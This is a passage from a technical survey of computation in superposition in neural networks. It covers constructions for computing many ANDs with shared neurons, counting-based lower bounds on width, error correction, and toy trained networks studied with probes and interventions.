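A small example uses eight features and 14 neurons. Each neuron connects to four features, so that every two features share exactly three neurons and every three features share exactly one. Each neuron adds its four inputs, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. The table shows four of the 28 ANDs when features 1 and 2 are active, with each neuron labeled by the features it connects to.

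| AND of features | Neurons they share | Outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1234, 1256, 1278 | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1234, 1357, 1368 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 4 | 1234, 3456, 3478 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 and 5 | 1357, 2358, 3456 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The other 24 averages are also 0 or 1/3, so a threshold at 1/2 gives all 28 ANDs correctly from 14 neurons. Neuron 1234 alone could not distinguish the first three rows, so the read-out averages several neurons.

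When three features are active, the reading for a pair with one active member is 2/3, so a threshold of 3/4 still works. When four are active, that reading rises to 1, the same as for a true AND when only two features are active, so no single threshold works for both cases.

In the general construction, each neuron connects to each feature with probability p, so two features share about p²d neurons. If both features are active, the average output of these shared neurons is at least 1. If only one is active, each shared neuron outputs the number of other active features it connects to, so the average is about (k − 1)p. If neither is active, the average is smaller still.

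So p must be well below 1/k, while p²d must be large enough for every pair to share many neurons. Hänni and colleagues choose p = log²(n)/√d. They prove that, for a fixed k, a width of order log⁸(n)/ε² keeps every reading within ε of the correct value. The number of neurons therefore grows only as a power of log n, while the number of ANDs grows as n².

Shi and colleagues point out that this power of the logarithm is very large at realistic sizes. For a million features, log⁸(n) is about 1.3 billion. But the proof allows for more neurons than are typically needed. For typical inputs with 100 active features, a rough calculation suggests that a few tens of millions of neurons would be enough, which is far more than the number of features but far less than the number of ANDs.

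### When the inputs overlap

In this version, each feature has its own input coordinate. If the features share d dimensions instead, a neuron reads its pn features through overlapping directions, which adds an error to each reading. The errors have random signs, so their total is about √(pnk/d). With p near 1/√d and k fixed, this stays small as long as n is below roughly d^1.5, which corresponds to a width of about n^(2/3).

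The abstract of the paper by Hänni and colleagues gives a width of order n^(2/3) for n features, but their theorem states a smaller one, of order √n/ε² up to powers of log n. For a million features, n^(2/3) is 10,000 and √n is 1,000.

Another of their theorems implies that this task can be done with fewer than √n neurons. It uses a layer with random Gaussian weights and no bias. The readout for the AND of two features adds the outputs of neurons that both features push in the same direction and subtracts the outputs of neurons that they push in opposite directions. When at most one of the two features is active, these contributions cancel on average. For fixed k and n up to any fixed power of d, this reads every AND with an error of order 1/√d, again up to logarithms.

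### Error correction in deep networks

A threshold can remove small errors from a final answer. But in a deep network, the next layer takes the slightly wrong values as input, and the errors could grow exponentially with depth. Hänni and colleagues therefore require linear accessibility, with every reading within ε of 0 or 1. A threshold that separates the two cases isn't enough, because the gap between them could be arbitrarily small.

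They illustrate the problem with a point in a square. Its two features are whether the first coordinate, x₁, is positive and whether the second, x₂, is. They argue that no ReLU layer can make the AND of these features separable by a threshold. The example does not support this, because x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) equals the smaller coordinate, which is positive exactly when both are. But the smaller coordinate can be arbitrarily close to zero, so even slight interference can change the answer.

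To stop errors from growing, Hänni and colleagues add error-correction layers, which work in three steps.

1. The layer reads every feature with its probe, which gives the correct value plus an error.
2. It writes each feature to about √(d/k) of the d neurons, with random signs.
3. It rounds each neuron's total to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2, with a staircase function that it builds from ReLUs.

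If the errors at a neuron add up to less than 1/3, rounding removes them. The remaining errors come from active features that share neurons, and they change the next readings by only about √(k/d).

Each neuron collects errors from about n/√(kd) features. If each error is about √(k/d), the total is about √(n√k/d^1.5), which is small only when n is well below d^1.5/√k. Borobia and colleagues also trace the d^1.5 limit to how much error this correction can tolerate.

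A network that alternates AND layers with error-correction layers can compute any Boolean circuit with n gates per level, if at most k gates are on at any level. It has width of order n^(2/3)k², up to logarithmic factors, and two layers for each level of the circuit. It gives the right answer on all but a negligible fraction of inputs. Shi and colleagues note that the proof is only a sketch.

At d = 4,096, d^1.5 is 262,144, but the constants make the actual limit considerably lower. If four features are active, each reading has an error of about 0.03. With a million features, the errors at each neuron total about 2.8, far more than rounding can remove. With 3,000 features they total about 0.15, and rounding still gives the wrong result at about 3% of the neurons. By this rough calculation, this kind of error correction is already unreliable at 4,096 dimensions, even with fewer features than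 dimensions.

### A lower bound from counting functions

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower limit on the number of neurons any construction needs by counting the functions that a network must be able to compute. Suppose the network has to output the ANDs of m chosen pairs of input features in an assigned order, where m is the number of new features. The order matters because later layers depend on each feature being in a particular place.

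There are m! possible orders, and each is a different function. The architecture is the same for all of them, so only the parameters can determine which order the network uses. Two different orders can't have the same parameters. The parameters must therefore have at least m! possible settings, which takes

log₂(m!) ≈ m(log₂ m − 1.44) bits

Three outputs have six orders, which takes 3 bits. A million outputs take about 18.5 million bits.

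The proof uses only m test inputs, each activating one of the chosen pairs, so the bound holds even when at most two features are active. The proof makes no assumptions about the activation function or the arrangement of the neurons, and the bound applies whether or not the inputs and outputs overlap.

The argument still works if the network can be wrong on a fraction ε of the test inputs, where ε is below 1/2. Adler and Shavit count only a collection of orders in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. The network's answers are always closer to the correct order than to any other in the collection, so each order still requires different parameters. Such a collection can contain at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! orders. For a million outputs and a 10% error rate, distinguishing that many orders takes 14.5 million bits.

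A network with L weight matrices of size d by d, and b bits for each weight, can hold Lbd² bits. Hence

Lbd² ≥ log₂(m!)

If the depth and precision are fixed, a network needs a width d of at least order √(m log m) to compute m new features. A network of width d can therefore compute at most order d²/log d new features.

### Storage and computation in 4,096 dimensions

At d = 4,096, d²/ln d is about 2 million, ignoring constants. The counting argument can include them. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, so it could specify the ordering of at most about 900,000 outputs with one bit per weight, or about 12 million with 16 bits per weight.

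The same 4,096 dimensions can store at least 6 × 10¹⁷ features if only two are active at once, according to the packing formula. Storage capacity grows exponentially with the number of dimensions d, while the number of features the layer can compute grows more slowly than d².

The gap arises because an activation vector has to identify only the features that are active on the current input, which takes 39 bits for two features out of a million. The weights have to specify how to compute all million features, including those that are inactive on this input. Storage bounds don't count the weights that produced the stored features. A network that computes its own features could therefore fill only a tiny part of its exponential storage capacity with arbitrarily chosen functions.

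### A construction that nearly reaches the limit

Adler and Shavit also describe a network that computes any list of m ANDs with on the order of √m · log m neurons, as long as at most two inputs are active. This exceeds their lower bound by only a factor of order √(log m). Ignoring constant factors, the lower bound for a million ANDs is about 3,700 neurons, and the network uses about 14,000.

The simplest case is a list in which each input belongs to only one AND.

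1. Each AND gets a random set of about log m neurons, called its output channel.
2. Both of its inputs add 1 to every neuron in the channel. A bias of −1 and a ReLU leave a 1 there only if both inputs are active.
3. The network averages over each channel to obtain the value of the AND.
4. It writes the m values to new random sets of neurons, and further ReLUs remove the remaining noise.

No ReLU comes between the averaging and the writing, so we can multiply the matrices for the two steps in advance into a single d-by-d matrix. The network then never has to hold the m averages, and step 3 doesn't need a neuron for each one. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, looked for this mechanism in small trained networks and found it.

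The width follows from the noise in reading and rewriting features. Suppose the code writes each of m features to about log m neurons. An active feature then shares a neuron with about m log²(m)/d other features, and the readout of each is about 1/log m when it should be 0. When the layer rewrites all the features, each neuron receives a fraction log(m)/d of these errors. The total error on each neuron is about m log²(m)/d², which is small once d exceeds √m log m by a large enough constant factor.

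Inputs that belong to many ANDs need different treatment. An input that belongs to t ANDs writes to about t log m neurons, and two such inputs overlap by chance in about t² log²(m)/d places. This overlap stays at the size of one channel only if t is below about m^(1/4), or 32 for a million outputs. Adler and Shavit give each input above this limit its own random code, much as Hänni and colleagues do, which works because there can't be many such inputs. Separate rules cover ANDs that combine an input above the limit with one below it.

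Thresholding makes the outputs exact, so these networks can be stacked to any depth without errors accumulating. Two ReLU layers can do the thresholding if the noisy values are all below 1/4 or above 3/4.

Handling more active inputs takes a much larger network. Adler and Shavit make many pairs of copies of the problem and assign each input at random to one copy in every pair. If k inputs are active, the chance that a given pair puts two particular ones in the same copy and the other k − 2 in the other is 1/2^(k−1). Covering every case takes on the order of k2ᵏ log n copies. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 140,000 copies for ten active inputs and 10³³ for 100.

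The exponential growth is specific to this construction, because the lower bound does not increase with k. The size of Hänni and colleagues' deep network grows only as k², but n^(2/3)k² is 100 million in the running example. So with 100 active features, neither construction can compute a million new features with fewer than a million neurons.

### One task or a whole family of tasks

The two papers seem to disagree about how wide a network must be to compute ANDs. A million features have about 500 billion pairwise ANDs. For that many outputs, Adler and Shavit's lower bound is about 3.7 million neurons, but Hänni and colleagues' theorem gives a width of about 1,000, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

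| Task | Active inputs | Neurons needed | Value for n or m of one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairwise ANDs of n overlapping inputs (Hänni and colleagues) | fixed k | √n/ε², up to logarithms | 1,000 before the factor 1/ε² |
| Any ordered list of m ANDs, lower bound (Adler and Shavit) | 2 | √(m log m) | 3,700 |
| Any ordered list of m ANDs, construction (Adler and Shavit) | 2 | √m log m | 14,000 |
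| Any circuit with n gates per level (Hänni and colleagues) | k | n^(2/3)k², up to logarithms | 10,000k² |

Computing all pairwise ANDs is a single fixed task, so the parameters do not have to specify one function among many. The ANDs are put in order only when someone picks a probe for each one, and the width in the table does not count these probes. A million features would require 500 billion of them, one for each pair. If a network had to pass on arbitrarily chosen ANDs in assigned positions, its weights would have to store the information otherwise held in the probes, and the lower bound would apply.

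The circuit construction has to handle a family of tasks because its gates can be arbitrary. Its width of n^(2/3) is above the lower bound, so the results are consistent.

Shi and colleagues point out that a difference between exact and approximate answers can't explain the gap. Thresholding makes readings exact if their errors are below 1/2.

### What the lower bound allows

The bound applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every function in a large family. A particular function may have a much shorter description. For example, a layer that copies its input passes on every stored feature and needs no adjustable weights. The random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues also has a short description, since a small program with a random seed could generate its weights.

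The order of the outputs may also not matter if later layers can adapt to any order. The parameters then only have to specify which ANDs to compute. Choosing a million out of 500 billion still takes about 20 million bits. But if the network computes the AND of every pair, there is only one possible choice, so this argument no longer gives a useful lower bound. When the network may make errors, Adler and Shavit prove a lower bound of only order m bits for the unordered problem.

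The count covers all of a network's parameters, so spreading them over more layers reduces the width each layer needs. Storing more bits in each weight also reduces this width.

Adler and Shavit interpret the bound as a limit on how far compression can shrink a model without making it less capable. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, because a compressed model has to keep only the function that training produced. To apply the bound, one would have to show that the model's tasks form the kind of family the bound covers.

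Adler and Shavit suggest how their argument might extend to language models. If training the same architecture on sufficiently different shuffles of a text with r words always produced sufficiently different models, the parameters would need on the order of r log r bits, but nobody has shown that this condition holds.

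## Do trained networks compute on compressed features in this way?

The constructions of Hänni and colleagues and of Adler and Shavit show that weights can compute on shared neurons, but not that training finds such weights. Researchers have looked for them in small networks with known tasks. Whether these networks share neurons depends on the task and on how training penalizes errors.

### The absolute-value network

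Elhage and colleagues trained a network to output the absolute value of each input feature. The features are zero on most inputs and otherwise lie between −1 and 1. They feed into a hidden layer of ReLU neurons, and a second set of weights, followed by a bias and another ReLU, produces the outputs. Because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a feature needs two neurons if it shares none with other features. With three features and six neurons, training produced this arrangement, with a separate pair of neurons for each feature.

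If each feature needed its own pair of neurons, the network's 40 neurons could handle only 20 of the 100 features. When features were active often, each neuron handled only one. A few neurons began to handle several features when each feature was active on one input in ten, and all 40 did so at one input in a thousand. At intermediate frequencies, the shared neurons mostly handled less important features, which had little weight in the training error.

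Elhage and colleagues worked out how two features can share a neuron in one of these networks. In their illustration, the neuron reads the first feature with weight 2 and the second with weight −1/2, and it writes to the two outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If only the second feature is active, at −1, the neuron's value is 1/2. The second output then receives the correct value, 1, and the first receives 1/4 instead of 0. If only the first feature is active, at 1, the neuron's value is 2. The first output then receives the correct value, 1, but the second receives 4 instead of 0. The unequal weights therefore keep the error small in the first output but make it large in the second.

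Another neuron inhibits the second output whenever the first feature would cause this large error. If it adds −5, the total is −1, which the final ReLU turns into 0. This fails only when both features are active. For example, when their values are 1 and −1, the shared neuron adds 5 to the second output, the inhibition cancels it, and the output is 0 instead of 1. Such inputs are rare if the features are sparse.

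### Fifty neurons and a hundred functions

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, trained a similar network to test a method that splits a network's weights into components. The network's target output for each of 100 sparse features x was x + ReLU(x). A fixed random matrix E combined the features into a 1,000-dimensional vector, with each feature along its own direction and the directions nearly orthogonal. A residual connection carried this vector forward, a layer of 50 ReLU neurons added its output to it, and the transpose of E mapped the sum to the network's outputs.

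A simple baseline gives each neuron one feature and ignores the ReLU part of the other 50 targets. The trained network had a lower squared error than this baseline and treated all 100 features about equally. For an input of 1, it returned about 1.6 instead of 2. It therefore seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution depended on sparsity less than computation in superposition should, and called it "compressed computation" to distinguish the two.

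### The mixing term

The advantage came from an accident of the design, as Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, showed. The residual connection does not return x exactly. It returns EᵀEx, which differs slightly from x because the random directions overlap. The neurons have to make up the difference, so their real target is

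ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − EᵀE

The matrix M mixes each feature into the targets of all the others. Its off-diagonal entries are overlaps between random directions in 1,000 dimensions, so their typical size is about 0.03.

Bhagat and colleagues trained the 50 neurons directly on this target and varied M. An ignored feature has a mean squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so the baseline averages 1/12, or about 0.083. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs. A network trained with M returned to the baseline loss as soon as training continued without it, so M did more than help training find a good solution. With random mixing matrices, the loss fell as the typical entry grew to about 0.03, and rose again when the entries were much larger.

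A rough calculation suggests why mixing helps. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the linear part of the target is (I/2 + M)x. Without M, this part has a strength of 1/2 in all 100 directions, and 50 neurons can cover only half of them. Mixing spreads the strengths from about −0.2 to 1, so the neurons can cover the strong directions and lose little by missing the others. Consistent with this, Bhagat and colleagues also found that the neurons read and wrote mostly along the 50 directions that M strengthened most.

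The explanation is incomplete, because weights that Bhagat and colleagues built by hand from M alone beat the baseline but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues also note that the published curves come from single training runs without error bars.

### Why the loss exponent matters

Removing the mixing term does not by itself make the network share neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and trained a network with 50 neurons to output ReLU(x) for each of 100 features, with two active on average. When trained with squared error, the network computed ReLU for half of the features and ignored the rest.

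When they trained on the fourth power of the error instead, the network computed all 100 functions about equally well. They measured evenness by dividing the standard deviation of the error across features by the mean error. This ratio was 0.999 for squared error, close to the 1 it would be if half the features had no error and the other half all had the same error. For exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8 it was between 0.028 and 0.046, and it hardly varied across ten training runs.

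Squared error does not favor sharing neurons among features because the rank of the network's output is limited. When each feature is active alone, at value 1, the outputs form the columns of a 100-by-100 matrix. Every output passes through the same 50 neurons, so this matrix has rank at most 50, whereas the correct matrix is the identity, with rank 100. By the Eckart–Young theorem on low-rank approximation, the squared errors must add up to at least 50. Computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the others gives exactly 50, so no shared solution can have a lower total error on these inputs.

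A shared solution can at best tie with the baseline under squared error, by spreading the same total squared error over many small errors. With any exponent above 2, these small errors then add up to less than the baseline's few large ones. For example, suppose an active feature with value 1 produces 0.82 at its own output and an error of 0.083 at each of the other 99 outputs.

| Solution | Squared errors, summed | Fourth powers, summed |
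|---|---|---|
| Half served, half ignored (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All features shared | 0.71 | 0.0056 |

The value 0.82 minimizes the fourth-power error in an idealized shared solution whose interference terms all have the same size. Shi and colleagues report that the trained network's outputs rise with a slope of about 0.81, almost the same. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim explain that the outputs shrink because this also reduces interference at the many outputs that should be zero.

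The rank limit does not apply to the absolute-value network, because its final ReLU acts on the sum of the neurons' contributions. This may be why that network shared neurons even under squared error.

### The code that training found

In the network trained on fourth powers, the weights from features to neurons fall into two groups. The large ones average 0.34 and the rest average −0.02. Each feature has large weights to between five and seven neurons, which form its codeword, and each neuron belongs to between 10 and 12 codewords. A positive feature activates the neurons in its codeword, while a negative one pushes their inputs below zero, where ReLU outputs zero, and leaves only faint activity in the other neurons.

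Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this description by intervening on the hidden layer. They took the neuron values that one feature had produced and assigned them to the neurons in another feature's codeword. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the second feature then had the largest output. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, and the exact values matter much less.

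The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights (cosine similarity 0.996). The pseudoinverse is the matrix that comes nearest to undoing the input weights. Borobia and colleagues point out that this makes the decoder a linear read-out, so the limits on such read-outs apply to it.

A much simpler network performs nearly as well as the trained one. It keeps the codewords but has only three adjustable numbers: one weight for neurons in a codeword, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. The next table compares the two networks' errors.

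| Network | Fourth-power error relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Trained codewords, three numbers | 1.13 |
| Designed codewords with small overlaps, three numbers | 1.12 |
| Random codewords, three numbers | 1.90 |
| Half the features served, constant offset for the rest | about 26 |
| Half the features served | about 28 |
| Random weights | about 56 |

The particular codewords learned in training are therefore not special, but small overlaps between codewords help. Some of the remaining gap comes from differences among the large weights. Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller weights, which accounts for about two-thirds of the variation. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could not explain the rest.

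This is good evidence that training can produce computation on shared neurons. The codewords also resemble the random sparse connections in Hänni and colleagues' construction. But the network has one layer, no error correction and only two functions per neuron. It also computes a ReLU of each feature separately instead of combining features.

### Networks trained on ANDs

The networks in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* do combine features. One has 16 binary inputs, 16 hidden neurons and one output. Its inputs are divided into eight pairs, and the output should be positive if both inputs in at least one pair are active.

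In the trained network, the two inputs of a pair had nearly identical weights to all the neurons that raised the output. For example, the inputs of one pair both had positive weights to the same six neurons, while two inputs from different pairs shared only two such neurons. Negative biases kept most single inputs from activating these neurons. Other neurons lowered the output when only one member of a pair was active. This pattern was regular enough that an algorithm could recover nearly all the pairs from the first-layer weights by matching each input with the one whose weights were most similar in absolute value.

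This network has twice as many neurons as ANDs, so it could have used a separate neuron for each AND, but it still learned overlapping codes. The researchers suggest that training is more likely to reach a solution with overlapping codes because there are many more of these than solutions without them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is therefore not proof that the network has too few neurons to represent them separately.

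A harder task used ANDs of four inputs, with 32 inputs in all and 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Training errors appeared when the number of ANDs reached about the number of neurons, and the researchers say these networks did not really achieve superposition. They explain the limit by counting weights. With 32 neurons, a network has 1,024 first-layer weights. About half of the neurons raise the output, and about half of their weights are positive, which leaves 256 usable weights. Each AND needs four positive weights on the same neuron, so 32 ANDs get about two neurons each. Errors began when the average fell below about two neurons per AND.

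That is far below what Adler and Shavit's bound would allow, but the bound is for ANDs of two inputs, and the trained networks could handle many more of those. The task is also easier in one respect, because a single output never has to show which AND was true.

Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network to compute the AND of every pair of its 100 inputs, three of which were active at a time. Each of the 4,950 pairs had its own trained linear read-out. With 1,000 neurons, the network learned to compute the ANDs approximately, but it did not use the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues. Every neuron had a substantial weight on every input, typically about 0.1 for three-quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

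The read-out for each AND adds and subtracts neurons by the same sign rule as in the random-weight layer of Hänni and colleagues, so every neuron contributes to every AND. The network kept this arrangement even when it had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron. Newgas argues that averaging over all the neurons reduces the error when few inputs are active, and that weight decay also favours spreading a computation across neurons. With ten or more active inputs, training began to favour other solutions, some of which just added the two inputs.

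### What a successful probe shows

Newgas found a similar read-out after freezing the first layer at random weights and training only the read-out. Training the first layer too reduced the error by only a constant factor. This agrees with Hänni and colleagues' theorem that a sufficiently wide random layer already makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable.

In a simple example, each neuron has no bias and independent random weights drawn from a standard normal distribution. When exactly two features are active, neurons whose weights to those features have the same sign have an average output of 0.80, and those whose weights have opposite signs average 0.33. When only one of the two features is active, both groups average 0.40. Dividing the difference between the group averages by 0.47 therefore gives 1 when both features are active and 0 otherwise, apart from random error, which is typically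 about 0.05 with 4,096 neurons.

A linear probe can detect "a French text that mentions a dog" in a layer that has never learned to compute it. Its success shows that the information is available, but the network may never use it. Repeating the test on a network with random weights would show how much of the probe's accuracy depends on training.

The calculation depends on how many features are active. With 100 active features, the typical error of the same read-out in 4,096 neurons would be about 3.6, making the read-out useless. A successful probe under those conditions would be stronger evidence of a learned computation, provided that simpler clues, such as words that accompany both features, could not explain the probe's success.

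The same problem arises with probes on language models. Newgas cites Marks (2024), who observed that the XOR of two features, which is true when exactly one of them is active, is often linearly readable in these models. Marks worried that a probe for one feature could learn the XOR instead if the second feature was always absent from its training data. In the network that Newgas studied, the XOR is readable even though nobody trained the first layer to compute it. But reading it takes much larger weights than reading a single feature, so ordinary training penalties would usually steer a probe towards the single feature.

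Shi and colleagues therefore ask for evidence about what the network does with a feature after computing it. Researchers usually get this evidence by changing the feature's value inside the network and checking whether later computations change as they should.

### What the next layer needs

Most of the recovery bounds apply to recovering all n feature values, but each neuron in the next layer computes only one weighted sum of the activation vector. A layer of 16,384 neurons therefore computes 16,384 sums, even if the activation vector represents a million features.

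If later layers use only 2,000 of the million features in the running example, the network can give each of those features its own orthogonal direction and fit the other 998,000 into the remaining 2,096 dimensions. A linear probe can then read each of the 2,000 features without error, however many features are active. Reading all million features correctly on every input would take at least 9,706 dimensions.

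A neuron may also need only a combination of features. To count how many of 1,000 place names a text mentions, it needs only one dimension shared by all the names. Reconstructing the features would require the layer to encode which names appear. The network may therefore need less width for its task than the lower bound for recovering every feature.

How much a network saves this way depends on how it arranges the features. If the features it uses have random directions like all the others, it saves little. Reading 16,384 features instead of a million lowers Vompa's typical-case requirement only from 15,300 dimensions to about 12,000, because the requirement depends on the logarithm of the number of features read, and all 100 active features still interfere.

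In a transformer, each layer adds its output to a running activation vector that all later layers can read. A feature that the next layer does not use may matter ten layers later. Fifty layers with 16,384 neurons each compute about 820,000 weighted sums, so the number of features used by at least one layer could still be very large.

### Evidence from language models

None of the trained networks in these experiments is a language model, and the largest has 10,000 hidden neurons and 100 inputs. The experiments do not show whether language models compute more functions than they have neurons.

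Elhage and colleagues noticed a suggestive similarity between their absolute-value networks and language models. Many neurons in the absolute-value networks had a large weight to one main feature and smaller weights to several others. In language models, a neuron's strongest activations often have one clear meaning, while its weaker activations have others. But some neurons in the AND networks were also used for several features, even though those networks had spare neurons, so this pattern has more than one possible cause.

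Error correction, which deep constructions need, would be more direct evidence. If a language model corrects interference, its later layers should shrink a small disturbance along a feature's direction but preserve a change large enough to indicate that the feature is present. According to Borobia and colleagues, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim disturbed the activations of large language models and reported signs of error correction specific to individual features. Such correction would support one part of the theory, but it would not show how many functions a layer computes or whether it uses fewer neurons than functions.
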